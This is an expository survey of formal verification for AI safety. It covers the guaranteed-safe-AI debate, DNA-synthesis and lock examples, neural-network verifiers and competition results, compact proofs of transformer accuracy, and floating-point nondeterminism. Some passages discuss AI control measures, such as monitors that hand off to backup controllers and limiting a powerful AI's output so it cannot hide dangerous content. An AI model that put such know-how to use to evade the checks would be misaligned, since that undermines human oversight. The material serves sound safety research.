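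A system can look well defined and still lack a specification. PDF, for example, has a maintained standard and many implementations. But people blame their PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair files that break the standard, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could not classify most files as definitely good or definitely bad. It spent several years formalizing the format for DARPA's SafeDocs project, but the resulting specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do.

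Dodds has had similar trouble with clients. Some provide two slides as their specification, and others a 7,000-page requirements document. When Galois finds that a system departs from the document, the client often replies that the difference doesn't matter or that the design changed months ago. Dodds therefore predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

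*Asking the Right Question* (2026) is more optimistic about having a person check the short, readable statement of a theorem while a computer checks the long proof. This works well when the statement is short. But *The Specification Spectrum* points out that proving an AI-generated system completely correct first requires a flawless and comprehensive specification, which for a large application could be as hard to review as the code.

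Dodds's evidence is strongest against complete specifications. Partial ones can be short and useful even for software that nobody could specify in full. For example, the Rust compiler guarantees that programs in the safe part of the language have no memory errors, whatever else they do. Guaranteed safe AI likewise needs only a safety property rather than a full description of the system. It is unclear whether anyone can find properties that are as precise as memory safety and also prevent serious harm outside the computer.

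### Can a proof reach the physical world?

In a December 2023 talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark wanted proofs that a harm is impossible under the laws of physics, so that even a superintelligent adversary could not cause it.

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology do not come as complete sets of symbolic rules. He cites the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs in the onboard software would not make the spacecraft fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

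Dickson also argues that an exact prediction needs exact data about the starting conditions, which are often impossible to collect. In 2024, scientists finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. AI may soon get much better at finding proofs, but Dickson sees less evidence that it will build the missing models in time. If building them takes superintelligence, they will be ready only after the danger has already arrived.

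Hatfield-Dodds thinks that adding a world model only replaces the problem of showing that an AI system is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

Omohundro replied in comments under Dickson's essay that physicists do have a complete formal theory of everyday phenomena. General relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics cover energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, while breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10. Other commenters answered that knowing the equations is very different from being able to solve them. Nobody can calculate in full detail how water freezes from particle physics. Engineers use approximations suited to a particular application, often chosen by observation.

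Omohundro's better reply is that a proof does not have to simulate anything. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring. Its total energy, ½mv² + ½kx², stays constant, where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the rest position. If k is 2 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 4 joules, then x² is at most 4, so the weight never moves more than 2 metres from its rest position. The proof does not require the weight's mass or its starting position and speed.

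The example answers Dickson's point about starting conditions, at least for systems with such a simple law. It does not account for an adversary, who could add energy by kicking the weight. Omohundro acknowledges that a formal model must also cover attacks on its assumptions, such as tampering with the steel in a beam.

### Conservative models and their price

Ammann answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The central idea is sound over-approximation, which means using a model that includes everything the real system can do and possibly more. The pump's world model did this by giving a range for the amount of drug left after an hour, without specifying which values were more likely. Modellers can use probabilities instead where they have good evidence for them.

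An overly cautious model can be too vague to be useful. If at most 80% of the drug remains after each hour, the pump can safely give 2 units at a time. If the maximum is 90%, the provably safe dose falls to 1 unit, and at 99% it falls to 0.1. If the engineers know nothing about retention and must allow for 100%, the only dose they can prove safe forever for a patient already at the limit is zero, so the guarantee is still sound but the pump no longer treats anyone.

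Ammann proposes modelling only as much detail as the task needs. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, and the hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. Adding three springs to the simulation approximated this well enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody proved a bound on the error, though, so the example is better evidence that simple models are useful than that sound ones are possible. Ammann would also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming data and switches to a backup controller when they disagree.

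Ammann also argues that we don't have to choose between a perfect proof and a mere estimate. A guarantee can be a bound on probability, as in the previous section, or can cover only a short period. A short guarantee is useful if a simple backup controller can always recover. Suppose a reservoir must stay at or below 10 metres, an AI controller can raise it by at most 2 metres an hour, and a backup controller can always keep it from rising. If the level is 7 metres, the AI can run for another hour, because the level cannot pass 9. At 9 metres, another hour could bring it to 11, so the backup takes over. Each check covers only the next hour, but together the checks keep the reservoir within its limit indefinitely, so the engineers never have to verify the AI controller itself.

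Ammann suggests asking a powerful AI to prove that its answer is the only correct one, to stop it from hiding dangerous content in a correct answer. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter asked how much economically valuable work involves problems with provably unique solutions. As a fallback, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI can convey by choosing among several correct answers. That would cover more tasks, but there is usually a vast number of acceptable ways to write a program or an essay.

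### The DNA synthesis machine

The dispute is sharpest over DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesis machines that could not make a terrorist's virus. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that a machine must formally verify that each sequence is safe for humans, and said doing so would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and a proof from first principles would need quantum chemistry.

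Dickson reads the requirement similarly. Predicting exactly what a new virus does would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A sequence could also cause harm without being a virus, for example if someone used gene-editing tools to insert it into a person's cells.

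Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences and sign each one cryptographically. The theorem would be that the machine makes only sequences with a valid signature. Tamper sensors would erase the machine's secret keys if anyone opened it. The terms "sequence", "list" and "valid signature" all have formal definitions. The proof would still rest on assumptions about the cryptography and the hardware, but it would not involve human biology.

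This makes the theorem feasible by leaving the hardest judgement to the board. If the board approves a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it without violating the specification. Useful research also has to wait for approval. In the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list, Hatfield-Dodds asked readers, as an exercise, to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. The board can make the approved list as cautious as it likes, but formal methods won't determine how cautious it should be.

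Ammann proposes a theorem of intermediate difficulty, that a given virus cannot enter human cells. A verifier would pair every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, it would model a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius to see whether the viral protein could help the virus get in. A virus with 30 proteins and a list of 5,000 surface proteins would give 150,000 pairs, a manageable number compared with 36 trillion cells.

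The rule is deliberately too strict and would block some useful gene therapies. Ammann suggests allowing certain risky fragments once researchers have an antibody that neutralizes them, and concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The rule also misses some dangers. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a sound model would have to include sugars as well as proteins. A sequence that encodes a toxin can be dangerous without any virus. Above all, the model of each pair would need a proven error bound, and finding one is a problem in biophysics.

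Critics and defenders were therefore often arguing about different theorems. Omohundro agrees that AI cannot yet tell whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmful. But the critics had reason to read the proposal as ambitious. Dalrymple and colleagues say a proof could show that, for a given sequence, the risk of harmful applications "remains below a conservatively specified bound". A signature check does not establish that, because it is a claim about biology and human behaviour.

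### Narrow domains and large ambitions

Ammann thinks guaranteed safe AI suits problems that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as managing power grids and supply chains. Ammann does not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Ammann hopes many narrow applications would together protect much of society's infrastructure.

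A sharply critical comment below Ammann's response is almost certainly by Hatfield-Dodds. The writer mentions a bet on the subject and an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, both of which match him, and another commenter agrees "with Zac". He complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the agenda is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, describes the agenda as vaporware and asks for a demonstration. He likes runtime monitoring, but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

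The objection to monitoring is weak, because a guarantee is conditional on a world model and a monitor checks whether that condition still holds. But the need for a monitor shows that the term "guaranteed safe" overstates what the method delivers. One researcher in the field made this point in the same discussion, and prefers to treat these proofs as one imperfect layer of defence among several. According to *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, Omohundro would rather try to close the world-spec gap.

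The complaint about shifting domains is harder to answer. A verified power grid would make some attacks by a hostile AI more difficult, but it would not stop the same AI from manipulating people through conversation. Ammann's own account of where the method works excludes that case. A defender replied to the charge of vaporware that the 2024 paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was already funding projects to test the idea.

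### A bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds considered this an excellent test of the whole approach and offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that it would fail. He made a similar offer about the library of machine-learning methods. Omohundro declined to bet. Someone who co-wrote the 2024 paper, most likely Goldhaber, took the bet on the lock and put up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

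Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified lock design that rules out mechanical picking, or if nobody has made at least three working copies. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds and loses if credible attempts have failed. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity.

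The bet was still open in early December 2026 because the first deadline had not arrived. Leaving aside the neutral outcome, the odds favour the taker if the lock has more than a one-in-eleven chance of success. Someone could therefore accept them while thinking that the project will probably fail.

The negotiations also ran into the specification problem. One commenter asked whether picking would include using a custom device that defeats the lock in some surprising but non-destructive way. Another replied that defining "pick" is a large part of the challenge. The two sides left disputes to an arbiter from the team that runs the LessWrong forum. A theorem about the lock would have no arbiter, so it needs a definition broad enough to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet.

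### Which theorems can be stated now

Even a theorem about software can be hard to prove if it depends on systems outside the program. A commenter under Dickson's essay noted that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. That theorem is about the program's own behaviour. Proving that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database is far harder, because the proof would need a model of every system the program might reach.

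Engineers can therefore state theorems today about a component's inputs and outputs, such as that gradient code and optimizers are correct, or that a synthesis machine accepts only signed sequences. They can also state theorems about quantities they can measure and bound, such as the amount of a drug in a patient's blood or the level of a reservoir. A theorem can also bound a model's error, provided the model's users accept the assumption about where new data comes from.

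Proving that a virus cannot enter human cells would first require models of molecular interactions with proven error bounds. Proving that a chatbot never contributes to serious harm would require a formal account of harm and a sound model of how people respond to what they read. Neither side claims to have these, and better proof search would not produce them.

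## Scale: proofs about trained networks

A developer who can state a property of a trained network still has to prove it for that network's weights. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Suppose an image x₀ belongs to class c, and the network gives each class j a score f_j(x) on input x. The network is locally robust at x₀ if f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

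The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. If ε is 1/255, each pixel value can change by at most one of its 255 steps, which nobody would notice. The theorem covers every image that close to x₀, but a different photograph needs its own proof.

### Bounding what a network can do

To prove robustness, a verifier calculates a lower bound on f_c(x) − f_j(x) over all permitted inputs. If the bound is above zero for every j ≠ c, the property holds.

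Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of these methods, little more than running the network. It applies the end-point analysis from Urban's two-input example to each layer in turn but, as in that example, does not preserve information about how the neurons' values depend on one another.

That loss can make the bounds useless. For example, a layer that multiplies its input by the matrix (1/√2)[[1, 1], [1, −1]] turns (x₁, x₂) into ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2), which preserves the length of every vector. If both inputs lie between −r and r, each output lies between −√2·r and √2·r. The two outputs cannot both be at their extremes, because x₁ = x₂ = r makes the first √2·r and the second 0. Interval bounds don't capture this, so they widen by another factor of √2 at the next layer. After 20 such layers, they are (√2)^20 = 1,024 times their original width.

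The true range has not grown, because two of these layers in a row return the original input. If the inputs were pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) that could change by 1/255, the interval bounds would allow changes of about 4.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", but adds that they work well in practice. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some steps of a more precise analysis with interval bounds for networks that read handwritten digits. This shifted the final lower bound by about 6 in a four-layer network and by 792 in a six-layer network.

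CROWN, the more precise analysis, bounds each neuron by linear functions of the network's input. Linear layers then add no error, so CROWN would handle the 20 layers above exactly. Error enters only at activation functions such as ReLU. If a neuron's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, CROWN uses the line u(z − l)/(u − l) as an upper bound on ReLU(z) and λz as a lower bound, where λ is a slope between 0 and 1. α-CROWN, a refinement, adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible.

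For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) for x between −1 and 1, and suppose the specification is that f never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5.

- Interval bounds give ReLU(x) ≤ 1 and ReLU(x − ½) ≥ 0, so they prove only that f ≤ 1.
- Linear bounds give ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and, with the best slope, ReLU(x − ½) ≥ ½(x − ½). Subtracting proves that f ≤ 0.75, which is still not enough.
- Splitting the problem at x = 0 settles it. If x is negative, both terms are 0. Otherwise ReLU(x) is exactly x, and a slope of 1 gives ReLU(x − ½) ≥ x − ½, so f ≤ 0.5.

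The last step is branch-and-bound. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks a neuron whose input could have either sign, treats the two signs as separate cases and calculates new bounds for each. It repeats this until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, builds these splits into the bound calculation, so a GPU can process thousands of cases at once.

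### Why the exact problem is hard

Splitting on an undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues that introduced the Reluplex verifier proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Here a solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

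The proof that verification is hard turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the task is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if that clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The term a − ReLU(2a − 1) rules out values between 0 and 1, because it is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. A network can add up such terms for all the clauses and variables, so its output shows whether an input solves the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

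However, worst cases may not be typical. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

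### What verifiers can now prove

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organizers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, report that α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in July 2026 against 12 other tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six of the 24 main-track benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

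| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence vectors (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
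| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The overall success rate somewhat overstates the field's abilities. Participants choose the main-track benchmarks by vote, and almost a third of the problems come from the sentence-vector benchmark, which uses tiny networks.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the contest, but some of its properties let only one pixel change, which probably leaves few neurons undecided. On a set of traffic-sign networks with at most 1.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples but proved no properties.

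Developers can make proofs easier by training networks for robustness, though this lowers their accuracy somewhat. One of the benchmark's six specially trained image classifiers labeled 57% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 35% of the images at ε = 8/255. A similar network labeled 84% correctly, and robustness was proved for 66% at ε = 2/255. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempted proofs were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

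AI is already reducing the labour of building verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. Its developers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it over two months. The tool combines mostly known techniques, so its result is better evidence that AI can implement verification methods than that it can avoid their exponential worst case.

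Memory is another limit. α,β-CROWN normally keeps the weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread them over two GPUs. One method halved peak memory but loosened the bounds in deeper networks, while the other cut it by 34–39% and left the bounds unchanged. In branch-and-bound, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes, so splitting up the weights helped less. Adding GPUs also doesn't reduce the number of cases to check.

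### Can a verifier handle a language model?

Large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each part of the input affects the others. Attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, so it is harder to bound than a layer with fixed weights. The vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly. Their designers replaced a standard component to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved at ε = 1/255, though the set excluded problems that a simpler verifier could solve easily.

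Ladner and colleagues list another tool, ACT, as having proved all 200. That result deserves caution because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples. An unsound tool could therefore claim a proof every time without anyone noticing. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Developers of frontier language models seldom publish parameter counts, so a direct comparison isn't possible. But GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the larger vision transformer.

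*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves narrower statements about GPT-2's attention heads, the units that select which words to draw on. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that attend to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues perturbed the vectors that represent the words in 60 prompts and tried to prove that each head's main target stayed the same. At a perturbation of 0.0005, they succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head but on only one for the other.

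These first-layer results are proofs. For results that span several layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error by sampling and multiply that estimate by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples in 450 tests, but sampling can miss the worst case, so the multi-layer results are not formal proofs.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a different approach, which replaces one mechanism inside GPT-2 with a short symbolic program and verifies the replacement, but not the original GPT-2, on 1,280 prompts. Bounds for transformers are still improving. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can verify many cases that earlier methods could not, and its advantage grows with network depth.

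Verifiers can themselves be wrong. A contestant that claims a counterexample must supply it, but one that claims a proof does not have to supply anything a small checker could confirm. Accepting the proof therefore means trusting the whole verifier, and rounding errors can affect borderline cases. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in 2026, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organizers hope eventually to require checkable proofs.

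### Compact Proofs

Local robustness concerns inputs near a given input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted a guarantee about a transformer's accuracy over all its inputs. They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and on average the transformers answered 99.92% of the possible sequences correctly.

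The simplest proof runs the transformer on all 64^4 (about 17 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. It also scales poorly, because there are 64^10 (about 10^18) sequences of ten numbers.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the transformers solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, and then copies what it attends to. In the sequence 50, 49, 20, 3, for instance, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the transformer outputs 50.

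Gross and colleagues used this structure to prove that a transformer handles a sequence correctly if it handles certain simpler sequences correctly. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Checking them takes about 2^25 operations, while brute force takes four million times as many. The check guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. This is below the true accuracy because the proof uses a worst-case bound wherever it skips a calculation.

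Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. They can treat attention as depending almost entirely on the size of each number, and put a worst-case bound on everything else. These proofs take about 2^21 operations, but the best guarantees only 70% accuracy, and some guarantee almost nothing.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how the bounds are computed. A proof that bounds two parts of the network separately loses the connection between them, just as interval bounds do. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking bounds. That step alone raised the guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of computation.

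They compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the mechanism, measured by how few free parameters a proof left unexplained. Brute force left about 2^30 parameters unexplained, and the shorter proofs left between 2^12 and 2^14. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the explanation fitted the transformer's weights more closely.

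The main obstacle was unexplained noise. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, each made up of a simple pattern plus a little noise. In the trained transformers, the noise mostly stays small when the matrices are multiplied. A proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to assume that the noise combines in the worst possible way, which makes the error bound orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee useless. Interval bounds fail on the 20-layer example for a similar reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

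### A negative result?

Dougherty, a formal-methods researcher, sees the study as a roughly negative result. Dougherty thinks it was the last realistic chance to formally verify neural networks before very capable AI arrives, and that similar proofs for real transformers would take too many resources. Dougherty would rather use formal methods on the software around the AI.

The number of operations in the 95% proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the sequence length. For 50,000 tokens and sequences of 1,000, it is about 10^20, ignoring constant factors, which a data centre could manage. But the shortcut to simpler sequences depends on the transformer having one layer and nothing except attention. Language models have many layers, with other components between them, and each adds unexplained noise. Their tasks also lack a specification as clear as "output the largest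 number". Dougherty's conclusion therefore seems right for frontier models, though more because of their depth and the lack of a clear specification than because of the cubic growth in operations.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) is more hopeful about the method because it can be used to test explanations of networks. Researchers who claim to understand a network can turn their explanation into a proof, then check how short the proof is and how tight a bound it gives. A vague or mistaken explanation will produce a longer proof or a looser bound. Compact proofs about small networks are useful for this purpose even if nobody ever writes one for a large model.

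In a 2024 follow-up, Wu and colleagues used the method in this way on small networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Proofs based on their explanation ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee, so the method revealed what they had left out.

Gross and colleagues also suggest giving up worst-case bounds and assuming that unexplained noise behaves typically. This might scale better, but the result would be an estimate rather than a proof. The estimate would be least reliable against an adversary who searches for unusual inputs on which the noise builds up.

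### The embedding gap

Even a correct proof about a network only establishes a property of vectors of numbers, while the network's users care about sentences, road signs or the position of a car. The embedding gap is the difference between a property of the vectors and a property of the real problem.

The sentence-vector benchmark in the table illustrates this. One of its networks recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers reworded each such question in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into a vector, and drew the smallest box that contained all the vectors. The theorem is that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The vector for another rewording might fall outside the box, where the theorem doesn't apply. When α,β-CROWN finds a counterexample inside the box, that point may not correspond to any sentence.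 The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the vectors.

The GPT-2 results have a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues calculate that perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The neighbourhoods covered by the proofs therefore contain no other text that a user could type. The proofs still give some information about how stable the attention heads are.

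The gap is much easier to close for small controllers, whose inputs are physical measurements. Vehicle, a tool by Matthew Daggitt and colleagues, lets an engineer write a specification in the units of the problem. Its standard example is a car in a crosswind that must stay within 3 metres of the centre of the road. Each second, a sensor measures the car's position to within 0.25 metres, and the wind's sideways push changes by at most 1 metre per second. A network takes the latest measurement s′ and the previous one s, and outputs a correction a to the car's sideways velocity.

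The property to verify is that a + 2s′ − s stays between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both measurements are between −3.25 and 3.25. A verifier can check this because it involves only the network's two inputs and one output. On its own, however, the property is not a statement about the road.

A short induction makes the connection. Let p be the car's position, v its sideways velocity and w the push of the wind, and suppose p + v + w is between −2 and 2. A second later the wind has changed by at most 1, so the new position p′ is between −3 and 3 and the car is still on the road. The network then corrects the velocity, and the new value of p + v + w is a + 2p′ − p. Sensor error makes this differ from a + 2s′ − s by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The new p + v + w is therefore also between −2 and 2, and the same argument applies to every later second.

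The network's training code rescales each measurement x, in metres, to (x + 4)/8, and Vehicle includes this conversion in the specification. Vehicle translates the property into queries about the network's rescaled inputs for the verifier Marabou, then passes the verified property to the proof assistant Agda, where engineers prove the theorem about the road. Vehicle can also turn the specification into a training objective, so that the trained network is more likely to satisfy it.

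VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, used to be so limited that benchmark designers had to build parts of a specification into the network as extra layers. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, can express nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks. TorchLean goes further by defining networks in Lean, where engineers can also prove theorems about the surrounding system.

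The car example works because a simple formula connects the network's inputs to distances in metres, and a few equations describe how the car moves. Nobody has a comparable formula that connects the vectors inside a language model to what a prompt means.

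## Nondeterminism: runs that do not repeat exactly

A proof about a network usually assumes that each input has exactly one output. On real hardware, the same program with the same weights and input can give slightly different outputs from run to run, which engineers call nondeterminism.

Nondeterminism is different from deliberate randomness. Chatbots usually draw each word at random from a probability distribution, and training code shuffles its examples. Both use pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value called the seed. An engineer who records the seed can repeat those choices exactly, but the computed results may still differ because of the way computers add.

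### Why the order of a sum matters

Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. The float32 format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 10^8 it can represent only multiples of 8, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8. In float32, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 therefore gives 0, but 1 + (10^8 − 10^8) gives 1.

A GPU adds a long list of numbers by dividing it among many cores and then combining their partial sums. In some programs, each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, using an instruction called an atomic add. The order of these additions then depends on the order in which the cores finish.

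Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this race is not the usual reason language models' answers vary, although many engineers blamed it. The calculation that turns a prompt into an output rarely uses atomic adds, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

The load on the server changes between runs. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch and picks the fastest method for a batch of that size. It may split one long sum across several cores to keep them busy when there are few requests, but give each sum to a single core when there are many. Other people's requests therefore affect the order in which the GPU adds one user's numbers.

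The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two words with nearly equal scores the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always picking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

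A model's answers can vary between runs without necessarily becoming less accurate overall. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a smaller Qwen3 model 1,319 school-level maths problems at three levels of server load. Its final answer changed on 33 of them, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Accuracy can vary more when the hardware changes too. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, cite a test in which changing the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation shifted one model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

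Runs can also differ for reasons other than load. In the experiments in *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a rerun matched the original at only 30% of positions, even with PyTorch's deterministic mode on. The cause was an attention routine in NVIDIA's cuDNN library. Turning off that routine made reruns identical and did not slow the model's output.

### What a proof has to allow

A routine that adds 4,096 products can return different rounded values if the hardware may add them in any order. A theorem that the routine returns one particular value is then false, so the specification has to allow a set of results, such as every value within a certain distance of the exact sum.

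A standard bound limits the rounding error in a sum of products, whatever the order of addition. Let n be the number of products and u the largest relative error from rounding a single result. If nu is less than 1 and nothing overflows or underflows, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the products' absolute values. In float32, u is 2^−24, so for 4,096 products nu is 2^−12 and the bound is about 2.4×10^−4 times the sum of the absolute values.

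This error can still be large relative to the answer. If the absolute values of the products add up to 1,000 but the positive and negative products cancel to leave 1, the error could be as much as 0.24.

The bound fails for sums in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. The format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so u is 2^−8 and nu is 16. The actual error can also be large. If a program adds 4,096 ones in bfloat16, one at a time, the total sticks at 256 because 257 rounds back to 256. If it adds the ones in pairs, then adds those results in pairs, and so on, it gets exactly 4,096.

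Real kernels usually avoid this by multiplying bfloat16 numbers but adding the products in float32, as Yang and colleagues describe for the GPU's matrix-multiplication units. Many then round the result back to bfloat16, which can magnify a small difference. For example, 1.003906 rounds to 1, but 1.003907 rounds to 1.0078125, the next number that bfloat16 can represent.

Fixing the order of the additions can give a much tighter bound. When a program adds 4,096 products in pairs, each product goes through 13 roundings, one for the multiplication and 12 for the additions. Using 13 instead of 4,096 in the bound gives about 8×10^−7 in float32 and about 5% even in bfloat16. Yang and colleagues changed a GPU compiler to enforce this kind of order, and 19 of the 27 kernels they tested ran within 10% of their unrestricted speed.

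### Rounding errors across a whole model

Bounding one sum is much easier than bounding a model that performs billions of them. That is why Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposed library of machine-learning methods with provable bounds. He expected nondeterministic GPUs and varying number formats to prevent anyone from proving useful bounds.

Omohundro replied that a proof does not have to predict what the hardware will do. It can use ranges that contain every possible result, then show that the final range does not overlap the unsafe region.

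Another commenter objected that the ranges would become too wide to be useful for a model like Llama 3 405B running in 8-bit arithmetic. In the previous section's 20-layer example, interval bounds grew 1,024-fold even though the true uncertainty did not grow. At that rate, the bound on an initial uncertainty of 2.4×10^−4 would grow to about 0.25 after 20 layers and 250 after 40.

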